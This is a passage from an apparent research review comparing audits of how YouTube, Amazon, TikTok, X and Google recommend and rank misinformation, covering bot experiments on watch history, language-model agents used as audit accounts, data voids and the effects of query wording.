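The averages also don't show how recommendations varied with the video being watched. After a video that supported a myth, 12.7% of first-level recommendations also supported one, rising to 22.2% by the fifth level. After a video that opposed the myths, 5.4% of first-level recommendations supported one.

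Albadi, Kurdi and Mishra (2022), in *Deradicalizing YouTube*, found the same order for Arabic videos hostile to religious minorities. These made up 30% of search results, 21% of first-level recommendations and 15% of all the recommendations they collected. They studied hateful videos rather than false claims, but they also compared searches on a topic with recommendations that can drift away from it.

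### How reliable the labels are

The crowdworkers in the 2020 audit often disagreed about what counts as pseudoscience. Three people labeled each video, and their agreement was only 0.14 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. After the researchers dropped the 915 videos on which all three disagreed, it rose to 0.24, which is still low. Two trained coders in the 2019 YouTube audit reached 0.80 on a similar measure.

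The first author checked every flagged video, so the shares in the tables don't rest directly on these labels, and few of the videos counted as pseudoscience should be mistakes, at least by that one person's judgment. But the researchers picked the videos for the accounts' watch histories, and for the 22-video test, from the set that the crowdworkers had labeled. Some of the 100 videos that built the pseudoscience account may therefore not have been pseudoscience, which could make the effect of history look smaller than it is.

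Missed videos are a more serious problem. When the researchers checked a tenth of the videos the classifier had put in the "other" category, 98% belonged there. An error rate of 2% sounds harmless until one remembers that the logged-out browser's related videos were only 1.2% pseudoscience to begin with. If the misses were spread evenly, every share would rise by about two points:

| Surface | Pseudoscience account | Logged-out browser | Ratio |
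|---|---|---|---|
| Homepage | 11.6% | 3.9% | 3.0 |
| Search results | 12.7% | 11.6% | 1.1 |
| Related videos | 5.5% | 3.2% | 1.7 |

The order of the surfaces is the same after this correction, and history still changes search the least. The fivefold difference between the homepages is much less certain.

The age of the data is harder to correct for. Papadamou and colleagues repeated their random walks in April and May 2021 and got similar results, with slightly less flat-earth content, but they repeated them only for related videos. Nobody can now repeat the audit of the logged-out homepage, because a fresh browser's homepage is empty. Chouaki and colleagues used a sports video to fill it, so their baseline is for a user who likes sport.

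Their preliminary results also suggest that browsing other sites may affect a logged-out user's YouTube homepage. They sent bots to news articles that fact-checkers had marked as misinformation, on sites where Google can track visitors. Afterward, the wording of the bots' YouTube recommendations was closer to known false claims by 0.0134 on a similarity scale that runs up to 1. Bots using a browser that blocks trackers showed no such increase. The effect is tiny, and a video that debunks a claim can resemble it as closely as one that promotes it. Bots that only watch YouTube would miss any such influence.

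### Vaccine misinformation on Amazon

On Amazon, recommendations were worse than search results. *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (Juneja and Mitra, 2021) reports an audit that ran 48 vaccine-related queries a day for 15 days in May 2020 without logging in. Juneja and Mitra collected the top ten results under each of the site's five sort orders, for a total of 36,000 results covering 3,180 different products. From the pages of the top three results, they also took the first item in each of five kinds of recommendation, such as "Customers who bought this item also bought". They labelled products as promoting misinformation if they promoted any health misinformation, including supplements sold with unapproved claims to cure disease and T-shirts with anti-vaccine slogans.

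In search, 10.47% of the products promoted misinformation and 8.99% debunked it. Among the recommendations, 12.95% promoted it and only about 2% debunked it.

Those percentages understate the gap between promoting and debunking recommendations because they count each product once, however often it appeared. The 12.95% is 240 out of 1,853 different products. Across all 16,815 recorded recommendations, the normalized score, which is the promoting share minus the debunking share, was 0.417, compared with 0.109 across the different products. At least 41.7% of the recommendations therefore promoted misinformation. Some of the repetition comes from visiting many of the same pages every day, but counting each product once can still leave out most of the recommendations a visitor would see. The YouTube shares from December 2020 also count each video once.

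Only some of Juneja and Mitra's queries were loaded, and they didn't analyze those separately. They gave each results page a rank-weighted misinformation score, in which the first of ten products has about 29% of the weight. "Vaccination is not immunization", a phrase that few people would type unless they doubted vaccines, scored the maximum of 1 under three of the sort orders. But the plain word "vaccine" scored 0.99 under at least one, so a query didn't have to be loaded to score high. Results leaned toward misinformation in Amazon's default order, "featured", and toward debunking when sorted by newest arrivals.

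In August 2020 the researchers tested the effect of account history, using 40 Amazon accounts. For a week, each account in the main groups performed one action a day on a book that promoted misinformation, was neutral or debunked it. Some only searched for the book, some clicked on it, and some also put it in the cart. Others followed an author. Homepages changed only for accounts that clicked on a product. When the book promoted misinformation, the homepages of accounts that only clicked on it reached a score of 1 on the fourth day, meaning that every product the researchers analyzed there promoted misinformation. The homepages of accounts that also added the book to their carts showed somewhat less misinformation. For accounts that clicked on neutral books, the homepage score stayed at zero all week.

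Account history didn't affect search results under three of the sort orders. Under "featured", the researchers couldn't tell whether it did, because even two accounts with identical activity seldom got matching lists. This is a serious gap, since "featured" is the default for shoppers.

As on YouTube, Amazon's homepage reacted to history far more than its search results did. But Amazon's homepage was 100% misinformation, compared with YouTube's 9.8%, and the difference in method probably explains much of this gap. The researchers took the top two products from rows with names like "Related to items you've viewed", and these accounts had viewed only anti-vaccine books. The user's clicks set the topic of those rows, as a query does for a search. YouTube's top 30 is a more varied mix. YouTube was also demoting some false content by then, while Juneja and Mitra wrote that Amazon had taken no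 concrete steps against anti-vaccine products.

### Language on four surfaces in Kyrgyzstan

*Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) audited more surfaces of YouTube, but it measured the languages used in videos and did not assess misinformation. It looked for what it calls colonial content, which in practice meant Russian-language videos recommended to people in Kyrgyzstan, a former Soviet republic where parents worry that YouTube is teaching their children to prefer Russian to Kyrgyz. Bots in the country recorded the homepage, search results, the autoplay video and the sidebar, and research assistants labeled the languages in 10,741 different videos.

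The audit is useful here for its method. Nearly every video has a language, so the same label works on homepages and in search results, and few items are off-topic. The researchers also took their queries from lists of popular searches in Kyrgyzstan, which is closer to ordinary use than searching for the names of conspiracy theories.

The mix of languages differed by surface. In the capital, Bishkek, a new user's homepage had about as many Kyrgyz videos as Russian ones. Searches on children's topics returned more Russian videos than searches on adults' topics, even when the researchers entered equal numbers of Kyrgyz and Russian queries. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as "TikTok" and "Minecraft", returned mostly Russian videos. When bots watched ten Kyrgyz children's videos and then browsed for eight steps, Kyrgyz videos were the most common at first, but by the last step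 English and wordless videos were each more common. Bots that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults kept getting mostly Kyrgyz videos.

Even this design doesn't put the same user through every surface under the same conditions. The homepage bots had no history, the search bots each entered a single term, and the browsing bots had first watched ten videos. The homepage bots got recommendations straight away, unlike those of Chouaki and colleagues. The search terms date from May 2023, so the homepage test may have been run before YouTube began leaving the homepage blank for new users.

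## Bot experiments on how each surface changes with watch history

Bot experiments can show how strongly a surface responds to watch history, even when the surfaces are hard to compare with each other, but holding everything else constant is difficult. Related-video recommendations depend most on the video being watched, and some of the best-known experiments changed that video and the watch history at the same time.

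### Age, gender and history in the 2019 audit

Hussein, Juneja and Mitra (2020), in *Measuring Misinformation in Video Search Platforms*, asked whether YouTube shows more misinformation to some people than to others. In their 2019 audit, they used more than 150 Google accounts to collect about 56,000 videos, counting repeats, on five conspiracy topics. Later researchers borrowed the audit's topics, labels and scores.

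The bot experiments began with new accounts. In Juneja and Mitra's version, eight accounts covered every combination of four age bands and two genders, and all ran the same 49 searches from one place. Other bots searched from states where interest in a topic was unusually high or low, such as Montana and New Jersey for chemtrails. Age, gender and location made no significant difference to the misinformation in the results.

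To build a watch history, each account then watched 20 popular videos on a topic. The videos either all promoted misinformation, were all neutral or all debunked it. The accounts ran the searches afterward, and the bots also recorded the up-next video and the five related videos after it. With a watch history, demographic details did seem to matter, but only in related videos and only in some comparisons. Gender seemed to matter in five, age in two and location in one. Male accounts got more misinformation than female accounts in four of the five gender comparisons.

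These demographic effects rest on very few accounts. In the age tests, for example, a group of 800 recommendations came from eight accounts, two in each age band. Recommendations to the same account aren't independent of each other, and a test that treats them as independent will find "significant" differences too easily. Two accounts can also differ by chance. In a trial run for a later audit, Srba and colleagues found that bots with identical settings shared only about 70% of their recommended videos.

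Watch history had clearer effects. The table compares accounts that had watched promoting videos with accounts that had watched neutral or debunking ones.

| Topic | Search results | Up-next video | Next five related videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | No difference | More misinformation | More |
| Chemtrails | No difference | More than the debunking group | More |
| Flat earth | No difference | More | Less |
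| Moon landing | No difference | No difference | More than the neutral group |
| Vaccines | More | Less | Less |

Related videos show a clear filter bubble for 9/11 and a nearly clear one for chemtrails, but the flat-earth results point in opposite directions, and on the moon landing the promoting group never got significantly more misinformation than the debunking group. Hussein and colleagues therefore overstate the pattern when they summarize it as a filter bubble for every topic except vaccines. Juneja and Mitra attribute the reversal on vaccines to YouTube's efforts to recommend fewer anti-vaccine videos.

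The evidence for the one effect in search is weak. The effect's p-value was 0.04, and with five topics there is more than a one in five chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck.

A more basic problem is that the bots recorded related-video recommendations beside the seed videos they were watching, so bots in the promoting group were on the pages of conspiracy videos and bots in the debunking group were on the pages of debunking ones. Some of the apparent effect of watch history, possibly most of it, may therefore come from the current video, which is the main signal on this surface. The researchers also didn't record the homepage, where history should matter most.

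### The 2021 replication

Tomlein and colleagues repeated the audit in March 2021 with the same topics and labels and as many of the original seed videos as were still online. Srba and colleagues then extended the analysis to the homepage. Each run had four stages:

1. A bot logged in to an account with an empty history, saved the homepage and ran five searches on its topic, such as "9/11 conspiracy". It waited 20 minutes after each search so that one would not affect the next.
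2. It watched 40 popular videos promoting the conspiracy theory. After each one it saved the related videos and the homepage, and after every second one it repeated the searches.
3. It did the same with 40 videos debunking the theory.
4. It deleted the account's history, so that the next run could start clean.

Ten bots ran in parallel on each topic, for 50 runs in total, and each topic took about five days. The table gives the average scores at the start, after the promoting videos and after the debunking videos. Higher scores mean more misinformation. The search column uses SERP-MS, and the other two use the normalized score.

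| Topic | Search results | Related videos | Homepage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | -0.07 → -0.06 → -0.11 | 0.10 → 0.42 → 0.07 | -0.15 → 0.03 → 0.00 |
| Chemtrails | -0.45 → -0.47 → -0.49 | 0.00 → 0.05 → -0.15 | -0.23 → -0.06 → -0.40 |
| Flat earth | -0.27 → -0.41 → -0.45 | -0.17 → -0.06 → -0.47 | -0.11 → -0.06 → -0.38 |
| Moon landing | -0.57 → -0.57 → -0.59 | -0.20 → -0.40 → -0.42 | -0.15 → -0.15 → -0.34 |
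| Vaccines | -0.60 → -0.63 → -0.68 | -0.10 → 0.04 → -0.37 | -0.22 → -0.26 → -0.53 |

Search results did not get worse after the bots watched forty conspiracy videos. The average score across topics improved slightly, from -0.39 to -0.42, and ended at -0.46. The only topic with a significant change in that phase was the flat earth, where videos promoting the theory disappeared from three of the five searches. The improvement was probably due to changes in the videos on offer over the five days rather than to watching conspiracy videos. The researchers had no bots that watched nothing during the same days, so they couldn't subtract such changes on any of the three surfaces.

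Related videos did get worse on two topics. The share promoting misinformation rose from 14% to 43% beside the 9/11 seed videos and from 2% to 13% beside the vaccine videos. After the bots watched debunking videos, it fell back to 13% on 9/11 and to zero on vaccines. The changes on chemtrails and the flat earth were too small to be significant. The moon landing score improved, though that could be chance too.

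On the homepage, the promoting share rose on four of the five topics:

| Topic | Start | After promoting videos | After debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 3% | 19% | 15% |
| Chemtrails | 2% | 10% | 1% |
| Flat earth | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Moon landing | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Vaccines | 4% | 10% | 3% |

Srba and colleagues tested for changes in a score that subtracts debunking videos from promoting ones, so they report a significant worsening only for 9/11 and chemtrails. On vaccines, the promoting share more than doubled, but the debunking share also rose, from 25% to 36%, and the score improved slightly. That improvement would not have helped a user who believed the promoting videos and skipped the debunking ones.

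On most topics, the scores for both surfaces dropped sharply right after the bot watched its first debunking video, when its history still held 40 conspiracy videos. The drop in related videos was expected, since the current video had changed. The homepage has no current video, so the drop there suggests that YouTube gives the most recently watched video far more weight than its share of the history.

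The 9/11 homepage is an unexplained exception. After the bots watched 40 debunking videos, misinformation still made up 15% of it, five times the starting level. Debunking videos made up between 36% and 57% of the homepage by the end on the other topics, but on 9/11 their share never rose above its initial 18%. Perhaps YouTube had fewer 9/11 debunking videos to offer, or its system didn't distinguish them well from the conspiracy films. Srba and colleagues also noticed that 9/11 videos led to conspiracy theories on other subjects.

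### How far to trust the homepage figures

People labeled all the search results and a sample of the related videos by hand. The homepage videos were too many and too varied for this, so a classifier labeled any that had not already been labeled elsewhere. Papadamou and colleagues had built the classifier for pseudoscience, and it was retrained on the new labels.

In testing, the classifier found only 65% of the promoting videos, and 68% of the videos it labeled promoting actually were. Missed videos would make the homepages look better than they were, which doesn't undermine the finding that they got worse. False alarms are a bigger problem when the measured share is low. The classifier wrongly labeled about 4% of neutral videos as promoting, and every homepage started at 4% or less, so those starting shares could consist entirely of false alarms. The rise to 19% on 9/11 is much too large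 for false alarms to explain, but a rise from 4% to 10% deserves some caution.

The debunking labels may be worse. The classifier labeled 47% of its videos as debunking, while the human coders labeled 22% of theirs that way. Some of the gap may reflect real differences between the two sets of videos. But a model trained mostly on videos about conspiracy theories might well mistake an ordinary science documentary for a debunking video, which would make the recovery in the homepage score look more complete than it was.

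Srba and colleagues had expected less misinformation than in 2019, given YouTube's promises, but overall they found no significant difference in either search or related videos. Results for vaccines got worse. After the bots had watched videos promoting misinformation, 19% of up-next videos debunked it, down from 77% in the 2019 data, and 11% promoted it, up from 1%. Chemtrails searches improved on average, and in two of them the share of results promoting misinformation fell from 45% to 12%. But the number of videos about chemtrails had also changed, partly because the singer Lana Del Rey had released a song with the word in its title, and an outside audit can't tell whether results improved because of a better algorithm or a change in the available videos.

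### The "Not interested" button

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a different result for related videos. In August 2022, each of their 140 bots watched 40 videos on one of four subjects: the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right. These are viewpoints rather than false claims, so the experiment shows how the surfaces change with watch history but not how much misinformation they contain.

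Each bot recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and beside one video, before and after building its watch history. The table shows the share of recommendations that matched the bot's subject.

| Subject | Homepage before | Homepage after | Related videos before | Related videos after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-right | 2% | 20% | 6% | 5% |
| Antitheism | 11% | 37% | 26% | 37% |
| Political left | 6% | 28% | 41% | 42% |
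| Political right | 9% | 29% | 12% | 28% |

The homepage changed significantly on all four subjects, by 18 to 26 percentage points. Related videos changed significantly only on antitheism and the political right. The chosen subject filled no more than half of the list on average on either surface, so Liu and colleagues call the effect a "stain" rather than a "bubble".

YouTube's homepages also included channels the bots had never watched. For the political left, 26% of the homepage came from new channels on the subject and 2% from channels the bot had already watched. For the alt-right, 5% came from new channels and 16% from channels the bot had already watched.

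Each bot then used one method 40 times to try to clean up its recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" on unwanted homepage videos worked best, removing 88% of such recommendations on average. Deleting videos from the watch history removed 77%. "Don't recommend channel" removed only 49%, because the blocked channels disappeared but similar ones took up 16% to 24% of the homepage. Watching neutral news videos, the closest match to the debunking phase in 2021, cut unwanted videos by 38%. Refreshing the page alone made no significant difference.

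None of these methods significantly changed the related videos. "Not interested" reduced unwanted ones by 9%. But only five bots tried each method on each subject, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Among the antitheism bots that watched neutral news, the share of unwanted related videos fell from 28% to 6%, but even that drop was not significant.

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who use YouTube. About 44% didn't know the "Not interested" button existed. Those who had used it to remove unwanted videos rated its effectiveness 3.4 out of 5 and rated "Don't recommend channel" 4.1, but "Not interested" had worked better in the bot experiments.

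### Why the two experiments disagree on related videos

Most of the disagreement comes from which video was playing when the related videos were recorded. Liu and colleagues reloaded the same video each time, because they expected the current video to have its own effect. Srba and colleagues recorded the recommendations beside whatever video the bot had just watched, which was a conspiracy video at the end of the first phase and a debunking video at the end of the second. The fall from 43% to 13% on the 9/11 topic therefore comes from comparing recommendations beside two different kinds of video. A person who cleaned up their history and then opened another conspiracy video might see no such improvement.

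The rise during the first phase is a fairer test of watch history, since the bots were watching conspiracy videos both at its start and at its end. On this measure, the two experiments agree better than their summaries suggest. Related videos got significantly worse on two of five topics in 2021 and shifted significantly on two of four in 2022. Watch history affects related videos, but less reliably than it affects the homepage.

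The teams also measured different things. Liu and colleagues counted whether each recommendation belonged to the subject. Beside a left-wing video, 41% of recommendations were already left-wing when the bot had almost no watch history, which left little for history to add. Srba and colleagues counted stance. The videos beside a 9/11 film may nearly all be about 9/11 whoever is watching, but history can still shift them from news footage toward conspiracy theories. On that topic the neutral share fell from 83% to 56%, a change that a measure of subject alone would have missed. YouTube may also have changed its system in the 17 months between the experiments, and neither team could check for that.

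Bot audits of political content also disagree. Haroon and colleagues (2023) gave bots partisan histories and recorded their homepage and up-next videos. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2023), in *How Audit Methodologies Can Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, cite this work as evidence that YouTube pushes people toward increasingly biased and radical content on both surfaces, and list several other studies that found a pull toward the mainstream. Liu and colleagues report that Haroon and colleagues could rebalance a slanted feed by having the bots watch mostly videos from the underrepresented side. That fits the quick recovery in the 2021 replication, though political slant is different from falsehood.

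### How training choices change the result

Chandio and colleagues suspected that some of these contradictions come from the way researchers build their bots, so they tested the usual choices one at a time. A bot first watched 32 videos, either fringe ones on subjects such as the flat earth or popular ones giving the accepted view. It then opened a video on an unrelated subject, either a popular one about Will Smith slapping Chris Rock at the Oscars or a little-watched fringe one about illegal immigration, and followed recommendations ten levels deep. Pairs of bots with different settings took each step on YouTube within seconds of each other, so that new uploads could not explain the differences between them.

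They measured the popularity and variety of the recommended videos and how similar their subjects were. They did not label misinformation. The average number of views shows how much each choice mattered:

| History | Popular starting video | Fringe starting video |
|---|---|---|
| Popular (32 videos) | 10.7 million | 7.8 million |
| Fringe (32 videos) | 4.9 million | 1.7 million |

Changing the one starting video lowered the average by about 3 million views, whichever history the bot had. In a separate set of runs, changing all 32 videos in the history lowered it by 2.2 to 2.5 million. So one recent video had at least as much influence as the 32 before it. Chandio and colleagues call this recency bias, and it matches the sudden improvement after the first debunking video in 2021.

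An audit's results can depend on how far it follows a chain of recommendations. Recommended videos averaged 13.7 million views at the first level and 6 million at the tenth, where they also came from a narrower range of channels. If one team stopped sooner than another, the two could reach opposite conclusions about whether YouTube leads people toward obscure content, even with identical bots. The order of the seed videos matters too, since an audit that ends its training on an extreme video will probably record more extreme recommendations than one that puts the same video first.

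Other choices seemed to matter less. Bots that were logged out but kept their cookies got recommendations much like those of logged-in bots, and clearing an account's history removed most of its influence. That is reassuring about the 2021 and 2022 experiments, in which the bots cleared their history after each run, though Chandio and colleagues do not say that a cleared account is as good as a new one.

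Chandio and colleagues also found no difference between bots that watched their training videos to the end and bots that stopped much earlier, even a tenth of the way through. They suggest that about 30 seconds may be enough for a video to count, but Liu and colleagues cite the audit by Papadamou and colleagues for a minimum of ten minutes. The 30-second figure is uncertain because Chandio and colleagues had only four sets of recommendations for each setting. When they compared bots that watched half of each video with bots that watched a quarter, the plausible range for the difference ran from 3.5 million views in one direction to 1.5 million in the other, so there could be a real effect.

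### Browsing on other sites

In all of these experiments, the history consists of YouTube videos. Chouaki and colleagues instead had bots read news on other sites before opening YouTube. Most of their 100 bots read 20 articles a day for five days. One group read articles that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had tagged as misinformation, four groups read news from outlets with different political leanings, and a control group read nothing.

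Similarity to known false claims rose by 0.0134 in Chrome but not in Brave, a browser that blocks trackers. The increase is small, and the evidence for it is weak. Chouaki and colleagues report no significance test, and if they divided the bots evenly among six groups and two browsers, each combination had only about eight.

They also report a single figure for the rise in Chrome, without separate results for the six groups, so it isn't possible to tell whether the misinformation articles had a stronger effect than ordinary news. The starting point was the homepage after the bot had just watched one sports video, so almost any drift toward politics and current affairs would bring the recommendations closer to PolitiFact's claims, which are mostly about those subjects. The result is a reason to run a larger experiment, ideally with hand-labeled videos, but it is not evidence about related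 videos or search.

### AI agents as sock puppets

The bots in these experiments watch preselected videos and, if they respond to recommendations at all, follow a fixed rule, such as clicking "Not interested" on the first video from a listed channel. Some newer audits instead use a large language model to control each account. The model processes every item and predicts what a given kind of person would do with it.

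Bots can help answer a question Hussein and colleagues couldn't settle, whether a platform treats people differently because of their age, gender or location. This is hard to test with real people because those who differ in age also differ in what they click. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues deployed 1,120 agents on X in the weeks after the 2024 US election. Each agent had one of 14 personas based on census data and surveys of political opinion, with 80 accounts per persona. Within each persona, some accounts differed from the rest only in the age, gender or location that X could see, so any consistent difference in their feeds has to come from how X responds to that detail.

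Averaged over all personas, these details made little difference. They did make a difference for particular personas, in either direction, about twice as often as chance would produce. This may explain the scattered demographic effects found in 2019, but the experiment measured political and toxic posts on X, so it can't confirm a finding about misinformation on YouTube. Its design would be better for checking that finding, since it used about 20 accounts in each condition and the 2019 audit used one or two.

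*PersonaAct* (2026) describes agents that process images and sound as well as text, because text alone misses much of what makes people watch a short video. The agents' training includes predicting what a particular user would do. When they were run on the Chinese video platforms Bilibili, Douyin and Kuaishou, the range of content in the feeds narrowed over time. The researchers tested only two personas, and a narrower feed isn't necessarily less accurate.

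*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test for misinformation. Two of its researchers, Pecher and Srba, also worked on the 2021 YouTube replication. The team set up 68 TikTok accounts, most of them running in September 2025, and used the language model GPT-4.1 to decide how each one reacted to videos. Each account built its interests by searching for its topic and watching 25 matching videos, then spent up to an hour a day on the For You page for 15 days. It watched to the end, liked and bookmarked any video that fitted its topic and stance. It did the same with cooking videos, a neutral interest included for comparison, and skipped everything else within a second or two.

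TikTok's For You page did not fill up with conspiracy theories. Among accounts trained on a single divisive topic, the eight trained on climate change saw six videos about it in total. The eight trained on vaccines saw 126, and the eight trained on the flat earth saw 735, though cooking videos began to dominate the flat earth accounts' feeds after about five days. The eight trained on US politics saw 5,117 political videos, which held a steady share of their feeds. Hashtags for vaccines and US politics were about equally popular, so Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity alone explains the gap. They can't show whether TikTok deliberately holds back topics that attract misinformation.

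These counts include every video about a topic, whichever side it took. The accounts trained on anti-vaccine videos saw about two vaccine videos each, so most of the 126 must have gone to accounts trained on pro-vaccine videos. The flat-earth results are less reassuring, because the accounts that acted as believers got mostly videos that agreed with them for as long as TikTok showed them the topic.

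Part of this result may be due to the accounts liking every cooking video they saw, which gave TikTok a popular and harmless interest to base recommendations on. Someone who cares only about vaccines gives it no such alternative, and a person with many interests might see vaccine videos become less common even faster.

The language model may also have misjudged some videos. In tests, it identified a video's topic correctly at least 95% of the time and its stance at least 90% of the time, but the researchers had found the test videos by searching for phrases such as "proof earth is flat". Videos on a real feed are often less direct. The model might have classed a wellness clip that only hints at vaccine injuries as unrelated. The account would then have skipped the clip, and the researchers would not have counted it.

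## Query audits of search

Bots that had watched 40 conspiracy videos got much the same YouTube search results as before. Changing the search terms can change the results completely. Researchers running query audits therefore vary the search terms, the location or the sort order.

Users supply words only in search, and those words set the subject and often reveal an opinion. The queries "vaccine safety data" and "vaccine injury cover-up" are both about vaccines, but mainly people who believe in a cover-up would put the second phrase in a video title. Search software matches videos to the query, so it tends to return videos by people who talk the way the searcher does.

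### Data voids

Sometimes few reliable sources have used the words a person searches for. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" for this. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies it to searches for which the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Its harmless example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of about 500 people. So few people write about the town that someone who built a website around its name could fairly easily get the site onto the first page of results. Fewer than 3% of Bing searches go past the first page.

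Data voids do damage when people with an agenda fill them and then direct others to them. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that he typed "black on white crime" into Google and landed on the site of the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. Almost no websites outside such circles used that phrase. Press coverage of the murders later gave search engines other pages to show, and white nationalists began promoting a different phrase.

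News events also open data voids for a few hours. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, people on Twitter and Reddit worked to link the town's name to the far-left movement Antifa before reporters had published much. Newsweek's headline attributed the claim to far-right media, but search pages cut off the attribution.

In the 2019 version of their report, Golebiewski and boyd also count as data voids terms that manipulators invent and old terms that most writers have dropped but searchers still use. They note that social media platforms have data voids too, because search there usually covers only what the platform hosts. For example, a health agency may have a dozen good web pages about a rumor but no video, so a search on a video platform would find nothing from the agency.

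"Flat earth" is a loaded phrase but not really a data void, because YouTube has plenty of videos debunking the idea that it can rank first. In a data void, it has no better results to promote. Golebiewski and boyd doubt that deleting the bad pages would help for long, because new ones would replace them. They want institutions to publish on the missing subjects instead. A search engine could also tell users when it has found little of use. No search engine did this when Golebiewski and boyd began their work, according to Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), in which boyd looks back at the idea.

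Google later tried showing a banner on some searches to warn that the results might not be reliable. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) collected 1.4 million queries from social media posts that told people to search for something, and ran each query on Google three times. The banner appeared for 0.021% of the queries in October 2023 and 0.015% in March 2024. By September 2024 it no longer appeared, although many of the queries that used to trigger it still returned low-quality sites. The researchers' own model classed between 0.44% and 1.16% of the result pages as low-quality voids, 29 to 58 times as many as Google had flagged. They trained the model on pages that had carried the banner, so it may miss kinds of voids that Google never recognized. Even so, voids seem rare among searches that people recommended on social media, at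 least on the open web. Nobody has made a similar count for YouTube or TikTok.

### Breast-cancer searches on TikTok

Jamie and colleagues published the most direct test of query wording in July 2026, based on a week of searches in May. They gave the language model GPT-5.4-mini the titles of 1,155 much-discussed posts from Reddit's breast-cancer forum and had it write 84 short queries in three styles. Half the queries suited a woman who had noticed a symptom and half a woman in treatment. The researchers ran searches twice a day from 30 new TikTok accounts, each with the profile of a 45-year-old American woman, and a program opened as many as 25 of the top results each time.

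The table gives the share of cancer-related results that contained possible misinformation.

| Style of query | Example | Noticing a symptom | In treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | "core needle biopsy breast" | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| Other patients' stories | "breast cancer not alone" | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Alternative medicine | "breast swelling herbal remedies" | 54.1% | 53.5% |

Searches using alternative-medicine terms returned about eight times as much misinformation as searches using medical terms. The searcher's situation made no detectable difference. Jamie and colleagues included the patients' stories to test whether everyday language was enough to bring up false claims, and found that it was not.

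Rates of possible misinformation for individual queries varied widely around the averages. For "natural ways to reduce breast lump", 87 of 94 cancer-related results contained possible misinformation. Even for the more careful-sounding "Evidence-based breast cancer recovery", 15 of 55 did. Possible misinformation was also common further down the results. In alternative-medicine searches about symptoms, the rate was 64% in the first five positions and 49% in positions 11 to 25.

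It is hard to tell how much TikTok's ranking contributes to this. Someone who searches for herbal remedies for a swollen breast will get videos about herbal remedies, many of which make false claims. To address this, Jamie and colleagues included queries that express distrust without naming a remedy, such as "refused chemo breast cancer". These could show whether queries expressing only distrust bring up misinformation, but the main figures pool them with the searches for remedies.

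Another complication is that each account searched in one style all week and the program opened the videos it found, so the accounts with alternative-medicine queries also built up a history of watching alternative-medicine videos. Watch history has little effect on YouTube's search results, but its effect on TikTok's is unknown.

The labels came from a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, which judged each video from one screenshot with the comments hidden. When the researchers compared it with human labels on 50 videos, it caught 16 of the 19 that contained misinformation and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 that didn't. That false-alarm rate, nearly 10%, is higher than the 6% to 7% of results flagged for medical queries. The rate in the full audit must have been lower, since the model flagged under 4% of the results for patients' stories, but a good part of the 6% to 7% could still be false alarms.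 No plausible error rate would account for the 54%. The model will also have missed claims that a video made before or after the screenshot.

Searchers could also encounter misinformation in the comments. Among videos whose comments the researchers could capture, they found misinformation in the comments on 36% of the videos labeled as misinformation and 10% of the rest.

### Loaded and plain wording in German

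In *Algorithmic content selection in Switzerland*, Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of loaded wording in searches about the Holocaust and COVID-19. In May and June 2022 they ran 28 German queries on Google and YouTube, half on each subject, and kept the top ten results. Half the queries on each subject expressed interest in a false claim. For example, they searched for both "corona-impfung" (corona vaccination) and "corona-impfung mikrochip". Trained students then coded every web page and the first three minutes of every video.

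Loaded queries returned more misinformation than other queries, but there was little overall. The worst were "corona-diktatur" (corona dictatorship) and "corona-lüge" (corona lie), for which up to 40% of Google's results supported false claims. Queries about the Holocaust returned much less misinformation, even when they used deniers' phrases.

The sources of the results suggest why. Museums, universities and other educational sites were the most common source for Holocaust queries on Google, and loaded wording hardly changed that. On COVID-19, plain queries brought up many government sites, but loaded queries brought up few. For "corona dictatorship" and "corona lie", online shops such as Amazon supplied many of the results. Educators have been answering Holocaust deniers for decades, on pages that repeat the deniers' words. Health authorities had had only two years, and were unlikely to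 title a page "corona dictatorship". The COVID-19 results look like a data void that nobody had yet filled, though seven loaded queries per subject are too few to be sure.

Makhortykh and colleagues also found more misinformation on Google than on YouTube. The comparison is biased in YouTube's favor because the students read whole web pages but saw only the opening of each video. Visiting the websites of left-wing or right-wing politicians and newspapers before searching made little difference on either platform.

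### Country and sort order

In the 2019 audit of YouTube, misinformation did not differ significantly between searches from different American states. In *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions*, Jung, Juneja and Mitra compared the United States with South Africa. For ten days in early 2023, they ran bots through internet addresses in three cities in each country. The bots searched for 48 English phrases about COVID-19 and saved up to 50 results under each of four sort orders, for a total of 915,440 results. Each bot had a twin that ran the same searches at the same time, so the researchers could measure how much results varied by chance.

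When results were sorted by relevance, YouTube's default, the South African bots got significantly more misinformation in the top ten than the American bots. With all four sort orders combined, the South African bots got more misinformation about 5G, Bill Gates and the contents of vaccines, while the American bots got more about how the virus spreads. The American bots also got more misinformation when they sorted by rating, and in longer lists of 40 or 50 results.

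The researchers call the gap under the default order large, with an effect size of 0.86. But this effect size measures how consistently one country scored above the other, so a small gap that held up day after day could produce the same value. In both countries, the default results leaned against misinformation on average. The classifier that labeled most of the videos was wrong about 15% of the time in testing. Those errors matter less here than in other audits because a video gets the same label wherever the bot is. Nobody outside YouTube can tell whether the company polices search less carefully in South Africa or whether its ranking follows what people there watch.

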